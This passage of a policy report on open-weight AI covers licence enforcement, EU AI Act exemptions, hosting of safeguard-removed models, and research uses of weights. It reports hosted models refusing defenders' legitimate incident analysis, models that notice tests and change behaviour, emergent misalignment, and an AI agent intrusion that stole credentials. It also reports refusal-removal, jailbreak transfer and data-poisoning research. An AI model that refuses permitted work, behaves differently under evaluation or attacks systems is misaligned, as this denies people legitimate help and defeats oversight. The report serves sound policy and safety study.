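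The 35.5% figure depends on a debatable rule. The researchers assumed that machine-learning licences require any project using the model to carry the original terms. Under the European Commission's compatibility rules, which were not written with such licences in mind, the conflict rate was only 3.2%. If a project contains only code that fetches Llama from Hugging Face when it runs, its developers arguably aren't distributing Llama and could license their own code as they like. The study is good evidence that restrictions stop being visible when a model becomes part of an application, but weaker evidence that a third of these links break a licence.

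People often neglect permissive terms too. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) looked for the documents that MIT, Apache 2.0 and a similar licence require. They found that 95.8% of the models labelled with these licences lacked the licence text. Among applications using models that did have complete documents, only 5.75% kept the model's copyright notice. By contrast, 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the study included their own licence text and a copyright notice.

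A missing text file creates legal risk for businesses but doesn't make a model more dangerous. It matters here because including the file is about the easiest condition a licence can set, and developers who neglect it probably don't check a list of forbidden uses either. However, none of these studies measured forbidden use itself. A project with the wrong licence may be harmless, and someone may use a correctly documented copy of Llama to commit crimes.

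### Why licences are hard to enforce

American courts have enforced open-source software licences through copyright, which binds everyone, including people who never read the terms. Chae and colleagues doubt that copyright covers weights, because it protects human authorship and a training run produces the weights automatically. No court has settled the question. If copyright does not cover weights, a licence on them works mainly as a contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website links to without making visitors notice or accept them.

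One remedy is to make people accept a use policy before they download a model. The Apertus team does this for its latest models, and its download page records each acceptance, according to Xu and colleagues. This gives the team much better evidence of agreement than a link to the policy would. But the models are under Apache 2.0, so anyone who downloads one is allowed to pass it on to people who never see the page.

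Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache 2.0 with the use policy attached, so that the permissions and restrictions would no longer contradict each other. But the revised licence would no longer count as open source, and it wouldn't help a developer find violators.

The best-known reported violation involves Llama. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the military's main research academy, had described using an early Llama model to build a chatbot for military intelligence work. Meta said any such use was unauthorised. Özcan and colleagues cite this as evidence that licences often can't be enforced, and conclude that access to the weights matters more than the legal terms.

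The case supports that conclusion more strongly than a secret violation would, because the researchers had published their work and Meta still had no realistic way to make a foreign military stop. The case doesn't show that Llama gave China's armed forces an important new ability. China's own companies have since released stronger models, so a similar violation today would probably matter less.

### Who has something to lose

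A licence deters people to the extent that breaking it could cost them something:

Expected cost of a violation = chance of detection × chance that legal action succeeds × loss if it does

Suppose a company sells a product that breaks a model's licence. It has a 20% chance of being caught, a lawsuit would succeed half the time, and losing would cost $50 million. The expected cost is $5 million, enough for the company's lawyers to take seriously. An anonymous fraudster might face a 1% chance of being caught, a 10% chance of successful legal action and a loss of $10,000, for an expected cost of $10. These figures are invented, but the difference in scale is realistic. For a foreign army, the expected cost is close to zero even if everyone knows about the violation, because legal action would almost certainly fail.

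Licences therefore add little protection against crime. Fraud and attacks on computers are already illegal, and someone willing to risk prison won't worry about breaching a contract. Restrictions matter more for lawful uses that the developer considers harmful, such as some military work or automated medical advice. In those cases the licence may be the only rule, and those it restricts are often businesses that can be identified and located.

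The largest open-weight models need data-centre hardware, which most users rent from cloud companies. A cloud company that wants to stay on good terms with a developer has a reason to enforce the developer's licence restrictions on its customers. This can stop some people who would otherwise ignore the licence, but not those who own suitable hardware or find a less careful provider.

Strict enforcement would also have disadvantages. Chae and colleagues, drawing on Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), note that each company writes its own list of forbidden uses, and these lists differ substantially. They think such restrictions are defensible only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the forbidden conduct is wrong. A ban on making malicious software meets that standard more easily than a ban on sexual content, which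 Google's Gemma licence also includes.

### How European law rewards an open licence

A developer's choice of licence also affects its duties under the EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Act lifts some of these duties for free and open-source models. To qualify, a developer must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It doesn't have to publish the training data or code, so an open-weight model can qualify without being fully open.

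| Duty | Free and open-source licence | Other licence | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Lifted | Applies | Applies |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Lifted | Applies | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Applies | Applies | Applies |
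| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and attack | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |

Systemic risk means, roughly, the danger that a highly capable model could cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes it when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the Commission can also designate models below that level. A common approximation for language models is:

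Training calculations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The larger Apertus 1.5 model has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens in total. That took about 7 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which is below the threshold. A model 50% larger, trained on the same number of tokens, would exceed the threshold, and its developer would lose the exemption no matter how open the licence was.

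Some of the extra duties are hard to meet for a developer that can't monitor its model after publishing the weights. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, issued in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act, acknowledges this. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code instead encourages publishers of weights to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

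The exemption gives developers a reason to avoid use restrictions. Llama's licence probably doesn't qualify, because it forbids some uses and requires the largest companies to ask for permission. A developer that adopted the revised licence that Chae and colleagues proposed could also lose the exemption, unless the Commission accepted narrow safety terms as compatible with a free licence. The law therefore exempts a developer from giving documentation to the businesses that build on its model, partly in return for dropping restrictions that criminals would have ignored anyway. This is a bad trade for safety, because those businesses can use the documentation to avoid accidents.

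Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By early December 2026, the Commission had held this power for only four months, too short a time to show how strictly it will interpret the exemption.

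### Hosting platforms as a second control

Most people get open-weight models from Hugging Face, so its rules affect many users who would never read a licence. The company's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Before uploading anything, users must also take steps to reduce the risk that it could help produce child sexual abuse material or terrorist content. The penalties are removing or disabling content and suspending or closing accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which tracks changes to the policy. The policy dates from April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change by October 2026.

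Much of the enforcement depends on complaints. When a user reports a model, they give a reason and the report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page. This lets the uploader and others respond, but it may discourage people from reporting anything that affects them personally.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, examined how the company applies the policy to models with their safeguards removed. In July 2026, the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as such. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. When the article came out on 11 November, other models by the same uploader were still available, including another altered version of GLM-5.3 whose files users could access only after accepting conditions. Models that other people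 advertised for attacks were also still available. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed that version of GLM-5.3 but not the other models.

The policy's wording may explain part of the difference. It covers models *designed* for attacks, and a model that answers every request isn't necessarily designed for any particular purpose. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into "an answering machine" and nothing more. Such models also have legitimate uses. Security staff may need working attacks to test their own systems, and evaluators need altered models to measure worst-case abilities, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work, said he felt torn about whether platforms should host such models.

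An uploader can evade a rule based on design by changing the description and leaving the weights as they are. GitHub, which hosts software, bans material that directly supports unlawful attacks already causing harm, with an exception for material that had a legitimate purpose before the abuse. This test is harder to evade by rewording a description, but it lets a platform act only after an attack has begun, which is usually too late for weights that anyone can copy.

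A platform could instead consider what an altered model can do. An old, small model that complies with every hacking request may be useless to an attacker, while an altered copy of GLM-5.3 could build serious attacks. Hugging Face could leave weak models unrestricted and require identity checks for altered versions of the strongest ones. Researchers could still download those versions but would lose some privacy, and Hugging Face would have to test many uploads reliably.

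### What a takedown achieves

A takedown doesn't stop a skilled group from removing the safeguards itself. Anthropic estimated that this would cost about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, so a takedown would add roughly that much at most to such a group's costs. It may be a much bigger obstacle for an unskilled person, who has to find another copy or pay someone to make one. In comments to Stokel-Walker, Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, made a similar distinction between criminals altering a model themselves and a platform distributing it to everyone.

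The benefit of a hosting ban depends on whether other platforms act too. In 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, banned models made to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai users organised to save the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face removed some models of this kind after Transformer's journalists sent it links, but left others up and didn't ban the prolific uploaders named in the article.

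Hugging Face has also treated similar models differently. It removed several that imitated the singing voice of China's president, Xi Jinping, but kept ones that did the same for Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. In one case, a co-founder of the company justified the removal by citing the terms of the software used to make the model. A platform can thus use a licence term to justify a takedown even if nobody would take that term to court, and it can do so selectively.

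Pressure from payment companies worked on Civitai because it had income to lose. Hugging Face is in a similar position, especially since Nvidia bought it, so public pressure may well work on it too. Such pressure has much less effect on an anonymous file-sharing network. Moving the models to one would still reduce casual use, because it would be slower and harder to search, and the files for the largest models can run to hundreds of gigabytes.

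### What the counts leave out

The number of altered models listed on Hugging Face grew from about 600 in 2024 to more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. WNYC's count covers models altered by one method, whereas Stokel-Walker's July figure covers three tags, so the difference between the May and July figures doesn't measure growth over the summer.

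The number of uploads can overstate the number of distinct models, because people often post the same altered model in several compressed formats, and each may appear as a separate entry. Some models may not work as advertised, because uploaders choose the tags and often test the models themselves. Other altered models have no tag. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which studies the use of such models in cybercrime, describes one way to look for them. The method maps the links between models and their training datasets, then uses a small set of known examples to predict which other models are likely to lack safeguards. The paper explains that a model can lack refusals because someone trained it on data from which refusals had been deliberately removed.

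Even a perfect count of the models would not show who downloads them or why. One popular model could matter more than thousands that nobody uses. Download counts are a better measure, but they can be too high because an automated system may download the same file many times, or too low because one person can copy a single download for hundreds of others. Outsiders also can't see the requests people make once a model runs on a private computer.

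Researchers can learn more when a platform runs the model as well as hosting the files. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) investigated apps that run on Hugging Face, partly by creating some and monitoring the requests they received. It found that 73% of these requests were sexual, and that 83% of the sexual requests (about 61% of the total) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Only 3% of the apps it audited showed any sign of safeguards.

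These figures come from a selected group of apps and can't be applied to altered language models, which people may use for different purposes. But they are much stronger evidence of misuse than a count of files, because the investigators saw what people asked for. Hugging Face can still filter requests to apps on its own servers, even when the weights behind them are public.

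## What safety researchers have done with weights, data and checkpoints

Supporters of open models argue that publishing them lets outside researchers find and fix faults. How much this helps depends on which components a study needs and whether researchers could get them some other way.

*The Use of Open Models in Research*, by Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews published papers that named one of eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, in the title or abstract. It covers up to 100 of the most-cited papers for each family, 516 in all. In 242 of these, the researchers had done something that required the weights.

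For comparison, Miller and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned closed models. In the 129 that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, researchers sent prompts and studied the answers but did not fine-tune the models. A separate search found eight papers in which researchers fine-tuned an older closed model through OpenAI's service.

The table shows what researchers did with the open models. The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers involved several uses.

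| Use | Share of the papers that needed weights | Possible with hosted access? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Partly |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% | Partly |
| Compressing the model | 27% | No |
| Other changes to the model | 16% | No |
| Further pretraining on large datasets | 8% | No |
| Combining models | 8% | No |
| Testing models on particular hardware | 1% | No |

Hosted fine-tuning is a poor substitute for having the weights. In mid-2025, OpenAI's service accepted up to 512 megabytes of examples, offered a few settings, and reported only error and accuracy during training. Researchers couldn't see which weights had changed or try their own training methods. OpenAI had halved the data limit while the study was under way, which shows how a company can disrupt research that depends on its service.

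The study is good evidence that hosted access rules out whole kinds of experiment. It is weaker evidence of how much safety research depends on weights, because Miller and colleagues calculated the shares only from papers that needed weights and didn't count safety papers separately. Many of the examples they describe are about making models cheaper to run or better at chemistry or Chinese. They also chose popular models, none of which had published pretraining data, so the study can't show what researchers do with data.

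### What prompts can't tell an auditor

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving auditors deeper access. An auditor with black-box access can only send requests and read the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the model's internal activity and the ability to fine-tune. The paper also recommends what it calls outside-the-box access, which covers the code, training data, documentation and results of the company's own tests.

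Their main objection to black-box audits is that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A standard statistical rule shows the problem. If an auditor sends *n* randomly chosen requests and sees no failures, then with 95% confidence:

Failure rate on similar requests < about 3 ÷ *n*

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. A service that answers 10 million such requests a day might then fail 3,000 times a day. This limit also doesn't cover requests unlike those in the test, such as a jailbreak invented later.

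With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure instead of guessing. The auditor can also look for evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor could train a small program to guess a user's politics from the chatbot's internal activity. If the program fails, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to users' politics. This is stronger evidence than a few dozen unbiased answers, but it isn't proof, because a better program might still find the signal.

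Prompts also test the whole system, not just the model. When a hosted system refuses a request, the auditor may not know whether the model or a separate filter stopped it. This matters for predicting what would happen if the weights leaked, because they would not include the filter.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box audits are easy to repeat, carry less risk than those with deeper access, and provide direct evidence about the system being audited. The paper also says their results accurately reflect how the system would behave in practice. That claim has become harder to accept because Apollo Research, an evaluation company, reports in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour in response. Apollo would itself benefit from deeper access,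 but Bengio and colleagues describe the same trend.

Casper and colleagues want auditors to have deep access to a model while it stays on the company's servers, and they don't argue that companies should publish their weights. Their paper therefore supports open-weight release only where companies refuse to give auditors that access.

### Studies that needed only the weights

According to Miller and colleagues, researchers in Singapore examined Llama 2 and Mistral models layer by layer to find which parts protect them against jailbreaks. They found several layers that were critical for safety and edited them. The edited models resisted jailbreaks and still handled harmless requests well. Access to the weights was enough for this work, but being able to prompt the models would not have been. The defence helps an honest operator whose users try to trick the model, but the tampering experiments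 give little reason to expect it to stop someone who can retrain the weights.

Arditi and colleagues also needed weights to discover that a single internal direction largely controls refusal. They had to change the model's internal activity, as well as observe it, to show that the direction caused refusals. The work explained why refusal training is fragile, but it also helped people who wanted to remove refusals. Published research on open weights can help both people who build safeguards and people who want to remove them.

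Research on how narrow fine-tuning changes a model's wider behaviour is a less straightforward case for open weights, because a closed model was used in some of it. In the 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, so the model seems to have learned from the apparent bad intent rather than from the code itself.

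The researchers did this through OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service, so the discovery didn't depend on published weights. An open-weight Qwen model also showed the effect, though less often. Explaining the effect took more access. Soligo, Turner and colleagues reproduced it in a small open-weight model and found a direction in the model's internal activity that accompanied the bad answers. Removing that direction greatly reduced those answers, even in versions fine-tuned on different data. OpenAI's staff later found a comparable pattern inside GPT-4o, where outsiders could not have looked for it.

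### Tracing behaviour to the training data

To find out when a model learned something, and from which text, researchers need checkpoints and training data as well as the finished weights. EleutherAI made its Pythia models for this kind of work. Biderman and colleagues introduced them in the 2023 paper *Pythia*, which describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, with 154 checkpoints each. Every model was trained on its text in the same known order, so anyone can work out which text it had been trained on by a given checkpoint.

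If a behaviour appears once and then persists, a researcher can use these records to quickly find when it appeared. They test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. Eight tests are enough to search 154 checkpoints. The researcher can then inspect the training text the model was given just before the change.

Biderman and colleagues used the models to study memorisation, which can expose private information. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. They tested whether models memorise more of the text that appears late in training, in which case developers could protect sensitive text by placing it early. Position made little difference, so developers would do better to remove sensitive text from the training data.

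This research needed the training data as well as the weights. A researcher can recognise a famous speech in a model's output, but without the training data cannot reliably tell when the model was trained on an obscure passage, or how many similar passages it was trained on and did not memorise.

For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang and colleagues resumed training the Allen Institute's OLMo models from saved checkpoints and mixed in passages about invented facts, so they knew the models had never seen them. Each time a model trained on a passage, it became slightly more likely to state the facts correctly, then partly forgot them as training continued. To be retained, a fact had to recur often enough to outpace the forgetting.

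This experiment needed the checkpoints, the original data and the training code. With only the finished weights, the researchers could have fine-tuned the model on the same facts but could not have shown how it learns during pretraining. The result suggests that data filtering could work even if the filter misses a few copies of a hazardous passage, but the researchers tested only harmless, invented facts.

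Newer fully open releases let researchers do this kind of work on post-training too. Xu and colleagues published checkpoints of Apertus 1.5 from successive stages of post-training, along with the data and code. If the finished model gives dangerous advice that the base model didn't, a researcher can test each checkpoint to find the stage that introduced the problem.

### Changing the data and training again

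A behaviour that appears just after a model trains on certain text may have another cause. The best test is to repeat the training with only that text changed. Biderman and colleagues tested gender bias this way. They resumed training from late Pythia checkpoints, with masculine pronouns in the remaining text replaced by feminine ones. The resulting models showed less gender bias on standard tests, which is good evidence that the original pronouns had contributed to it.

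Checkpoints make such experiments much cheaper:

Cost of the repeat ≈ share of training repeated × cost of the full run

In one version, Biderman and colleagues repeated only the last 7% of training. Doing the same for a model as expensive as Olmo 3 would cost roughly $190,000 instead of $2.75 million. Most university groups would still struggle to afford that, but the smaller Pythia models cost far less.

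Other questions require training a model from the beginning. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, a 2024 paper, Yiming Zhang, Javier Rando and colleagues studied what happens if someone plants harmful text on the web and a developer collects it. They used OLMo's public code and data to train models with up to 7 billion weights. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, the effects of three of the four attacks they tried survived post-training. The simplest attack, which made a model produce gibberish, needed only 0.001%. Developers therefore can't count on post-training to remove the effects of poisoned data. The *Deep Ignorance* filtering experiments also relied on full training runs, because nobody can tell from a finished model how it would have behaved without certain text.

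Neither hosted services nor published weights make this kind of experiment possible. A group with the code, the data and enough computing power can train its own models, so a fully open small model is more useful for this research than the weights of a much stronger one.

### When hosted models refuse to help defenders

Open weights also have a defensive use outside research. In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's network through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

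The company's staff first tried leading hosted models. The log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

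Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later identified Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work. By then OpenAI had said that a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, had driven the intrusion. So closed models carried out an attack that an open-weight model helped to investigate.

The staff needed only the weights and software to run them, not training data or checkpoints. GLM-5.2 may have suited the job because its refusals in CAISI's tests seemed to depend mainly on whether a request sounded malicious.

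This is one incident, described by a company whose business depends on open models, and nobody has measured how often defenders face the same problem. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and check it before an attack happens. The advice is sound for a company with its own servers, but many small organisations couldn't run a model of that size.

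A hosting company could approve security teams in advance and give them a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos. That would solve the refusal problem for those teams, but they would still have to send stolen passwords and other sensitive data to an outside company during an emergency.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) argues that open models provide balance between attackers and defenders. He wrote it amid a wave of serious software flaws in October 2026 and admits he is nervous about his position. The Hugging Face case shows that open models can help defenders, but it can't show that this benefit outweighs the help attackers get from the same weights.

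### Whether vetted access could replace publication

If researchers mainly need to look inside models, companies could let selected people do so without publishing anything, an arrangement called structured access. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed earlier research and interviewed AI researchers about what they needed. Lack of access often limited the researchers' work, but the type of access they needed varied greatly between fields. Bucknall and Trager recommend a research API that would offer more than the ordinary commercial service.

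Casper and colleagues describe how companies could safely give auditors access to a model's internals. An API could run an auditor's own analysis on the model and return the results while the weights stay on the company's servers. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model first. For unrestricted work, they could visit a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts could bind them to confidentiality, as in financial auditing. However, nobody has yet designed an API that is both secure and flexible enough for rigorous audits, because some of the internal values an auditor might request could be used to reconstruct the weights.

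The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that includes. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can send prompts and receive minimal information about the model. The middle level adds limited access to internals and substantial information about the model. At the highest, evaluators can examine and fine-tune the whole model and receive comprehensive information, including about its training. The paper suggests the lowest level for minor updates and the highest for models whose abilities have increased sharply. Casper is a co-author, so this proposal isn't independent support for his earlier paper.

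In practice, access has mostly stayed near the lowest level. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access to model internals, source code and training data "currently highly limited" and notes that it depends on the developer's discretion. Evaluators may also get little time. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK's AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) records that Anthropic offered safety researchers $1,000 in credits for its ordinary API, under the usual rules. The only outside researcher it names as having been given the same access as Anthropic's employees is Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

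OpenAI has expanded outside access to its models in stages. It first invited researchers to apply to test its next models, in *Early access for safety testing*. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it said independent assessments help protect against blind spots. In November 2026, it announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" with access to some internal models and training processes.

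In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), critics said this arrangement fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

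Unlike publication, structured access lets evaluators find a dangerous ability before release, while the company can still address it. It also lets them study the strongest models, which companies rarely publish. For auditing a particular closed model, well-designed access could provide nearly everything that published weights would.

Access controlled by the company is a weaker replacement for open-ended research. OpenAI's scheme covers four organisations, while any university with suitable hardware can work on a published model without asking permission. Solaiman and colleagues warn that a company that selects researchers by their expertise may miss contributions nobody foresaw. The company may also avoid selecting its harshest critics. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends an independently run access programme, stable model versions, and a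 "safe harbour" policy to protect researchers. These measures would reduce the company's control over who studies its models, but there is little sign so far that companies will adopt them voluntarily.

Security and cost are legitimate obstacles, since evaluators who work for several companies could carry secrets between them and supervising visitors takes staff time. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, recommends that companies not let such concerns impede safety-critical evaluations. That seems right for most audits, because companies already trust many employees with the same information.

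### Whether findings carry over to the strongest models

Research on open models is more valuable when its findings also apply to closed models, as some clearly do. Casper and colleagues report that researchers used open models to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Miller and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples weakened the refusals of both GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama 2. In another, both GPT-3 and an early Llama model learned statements of the form "A is B" but could not infer that B is A.

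These are encouraging cases, but researchers are more likely to publish a striking result that carries over than one that doesn't. Other findings change with model size. In a second 2023 paper, Biderman and colleagues tried to use small Pythia models to predict which passages the largest one would memorise, but the smallest models missed most of them. A developer who checked only a small model for leaks of private text would be falsely reassured about the larger one.

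Some models behave differently when they notice a test, and researchers can't learn much about this behaviour from a weak model that can't recognise one. Most of the open models in the Georgetown study had between 7 and 70 billion weights and came out before May 2024, so findings from that period may not hold for current systems.

Researchers who need only weights can use newer models, which trail the best closed ones by a few months. They are now limited more by data-centre hardware than by permission to use the models. Researchers who also need training data and checkpoints have to use weaker models, but they can partly make up for this by repeating an experiment at several model sizes. An effect is more likely to appear in a larger model if it stays the same or grows steadily from 600 million to 7 billion weights than if it has been seen at only one size.

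Someone still has to test the closed model itself. In the research on narrow fine-tuning, different kinds of access complemented each other. Outsiders discovered the effect through a hosted service, others explained it using open weights, and OpenAI's staff then looked for a similar mechanism inside GPT-4o. Independent researchers could have done that last step too if they had been given structured access.

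## Five releases compared, from GPT-2 to Apertus 1.5

Between 2019 and 2026, developers released five well-known models, each in a different way. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights in stages. Stability AI published Stable Diffusion with a separate filter and a licence that restricted how the model could be used. Meta gave LLaMA only to researchers it had approved. Z.ai let security partners try GLM-5.3 before anyone else could download it, and a group of Swiss institutions published nearly everything behind Apertus 1.5. These cases include leaks, rivals and real users, which controlled experiments leave out.

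### GPT-2: four steps over nine months

In February 2019, OpenAI said it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. It published a paper and the smallest of four versions, then released the second in May, the third in August and the full model in November.

OpenAI spent the interval studying the risks, partly with four outside research groups. In surveys by Cornell researchers, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, so releasing the full model seemed likely to add little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use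 alone.

OpenAI's *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019) reported no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that the company could not know about every threat. OpenAI had not trained the model to refuse anything, so there were no safeguards to remove. The published weights helped privacy research. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce about 600 passages from its training text, some with people's contact details. They needed OpenAI's help to check the passages because the company had never published the training text.

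Releasing GPT-2 in stages worked fairly well for learning, since each version gave OpenAI evidence about the next, but less well for restricting access, because two students had published their own copy by August. The lack of known misuse could mean that the delay helped, that the danger was never great, or that nobody noticed the misuse.

### Stable Diffusion: a filter outside the weights

Researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway developed Stable Diffusion, using computing power paid for by Stability AI. Stability AI gave researchers access on 10 August 2022 and planned a wider release, but the weights leaked before it published them on 22 August. The release included code and a licence that prohibited a list of harmful uses. The training images could also be traced through LAION's public list of links.

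Stability AI promised to make image generation available to everyone and asked people to use it ethically and legally. Its main technical precaution for Stable Diffusion was a filter in the accompanying software that checked each finished image and blanked out sexual ones. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), Rando and colleagues found that the filter checked for 17 sexual concepts but ignored violence and gore. The filter was also separate from the weights, so people running the model themselves could leave it out, which meant it could shield users from unwanted sexual images but not stop deliberate misuse.

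The misuse that followed is the best documented of the five cases. In October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, reported that people had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal under British law. Offenders on such forums discussed openly available image models, including Stable Diffusion. Thiel's audit later found links to abuse images in the training list.

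Better data filtering can make a new model safer, but people can keep using older versions. Stability AI removed much more sexual material from the training images for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Many users complained about the results and kept using the earlier versions. Runway deleted its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024, but other copies remained.

Researchers benefited from having both the weights and the list of training images. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues used captions from the list as prompts and found about 100 near-copies of training images in the output. They used the list both to choose which captions to try and to recognise copies.

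### LLaMA: research access that lasted a week

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It published a paper and inference code, but gave the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. Meta said this would help prevent misuse while letting academics study a strong model they couldn't afford to train. By 3 March, someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta had the files removed from some sites, but this did little to limit their spread.

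An arrangement like this depends on the least careful person who receives the files:

Chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of recipients and *p* is each one's chance of leaking the weights. If *p* is only 0.1%, the chance of a leak is 1% with ten recipients and 63% with 1,000. Vetting applicants lowers *p*, but a programme serving a whole research field needs many recipients. Structured access avoids the problem because researchers never hold the weights.

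Other people built on the weights almost immediately. In March, Stanford researchers fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions for less than $600. They took their public demo offline within days, partly because the model produced false and harmful text. In April, the company Together and its partners used the description of LLaMA's training data in Meta's paper to assemble a similar public dataset. Meta had not trained LLaMA to refuse requests, so the leaked model had no built-in safeguards.

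Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta in June 2023 about their fears of fraud, malicious software and harassment. There is little evidence that the leak itself caused such harm. The Chinese military researchers who built an intelligence chatbot used an early Llama model, but it isn't clear that they depended on the leaked copy. The benefits for research are easier to trace. Researchers developed one well-known jailbreak on chat models fine-tuned from LLaMA, then found that it also worked on closed models from several companies.

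Meta did not respond by becoming more restrictive. In July 2023 it published the weights of Llama 2 for almost everyone, including most businesses.

### GLM-5.3: partners first, then everyone

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights two weeks later. According to Axios, the company had trained the model in controlled environments specifically to find software flaws. Wired's *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) quotes Z.ai's announcement, which acknowledged "clear dual-use risks", meaning that attackers as well as defenders could use the model's skills. Selected security partners therefore tested the model first.

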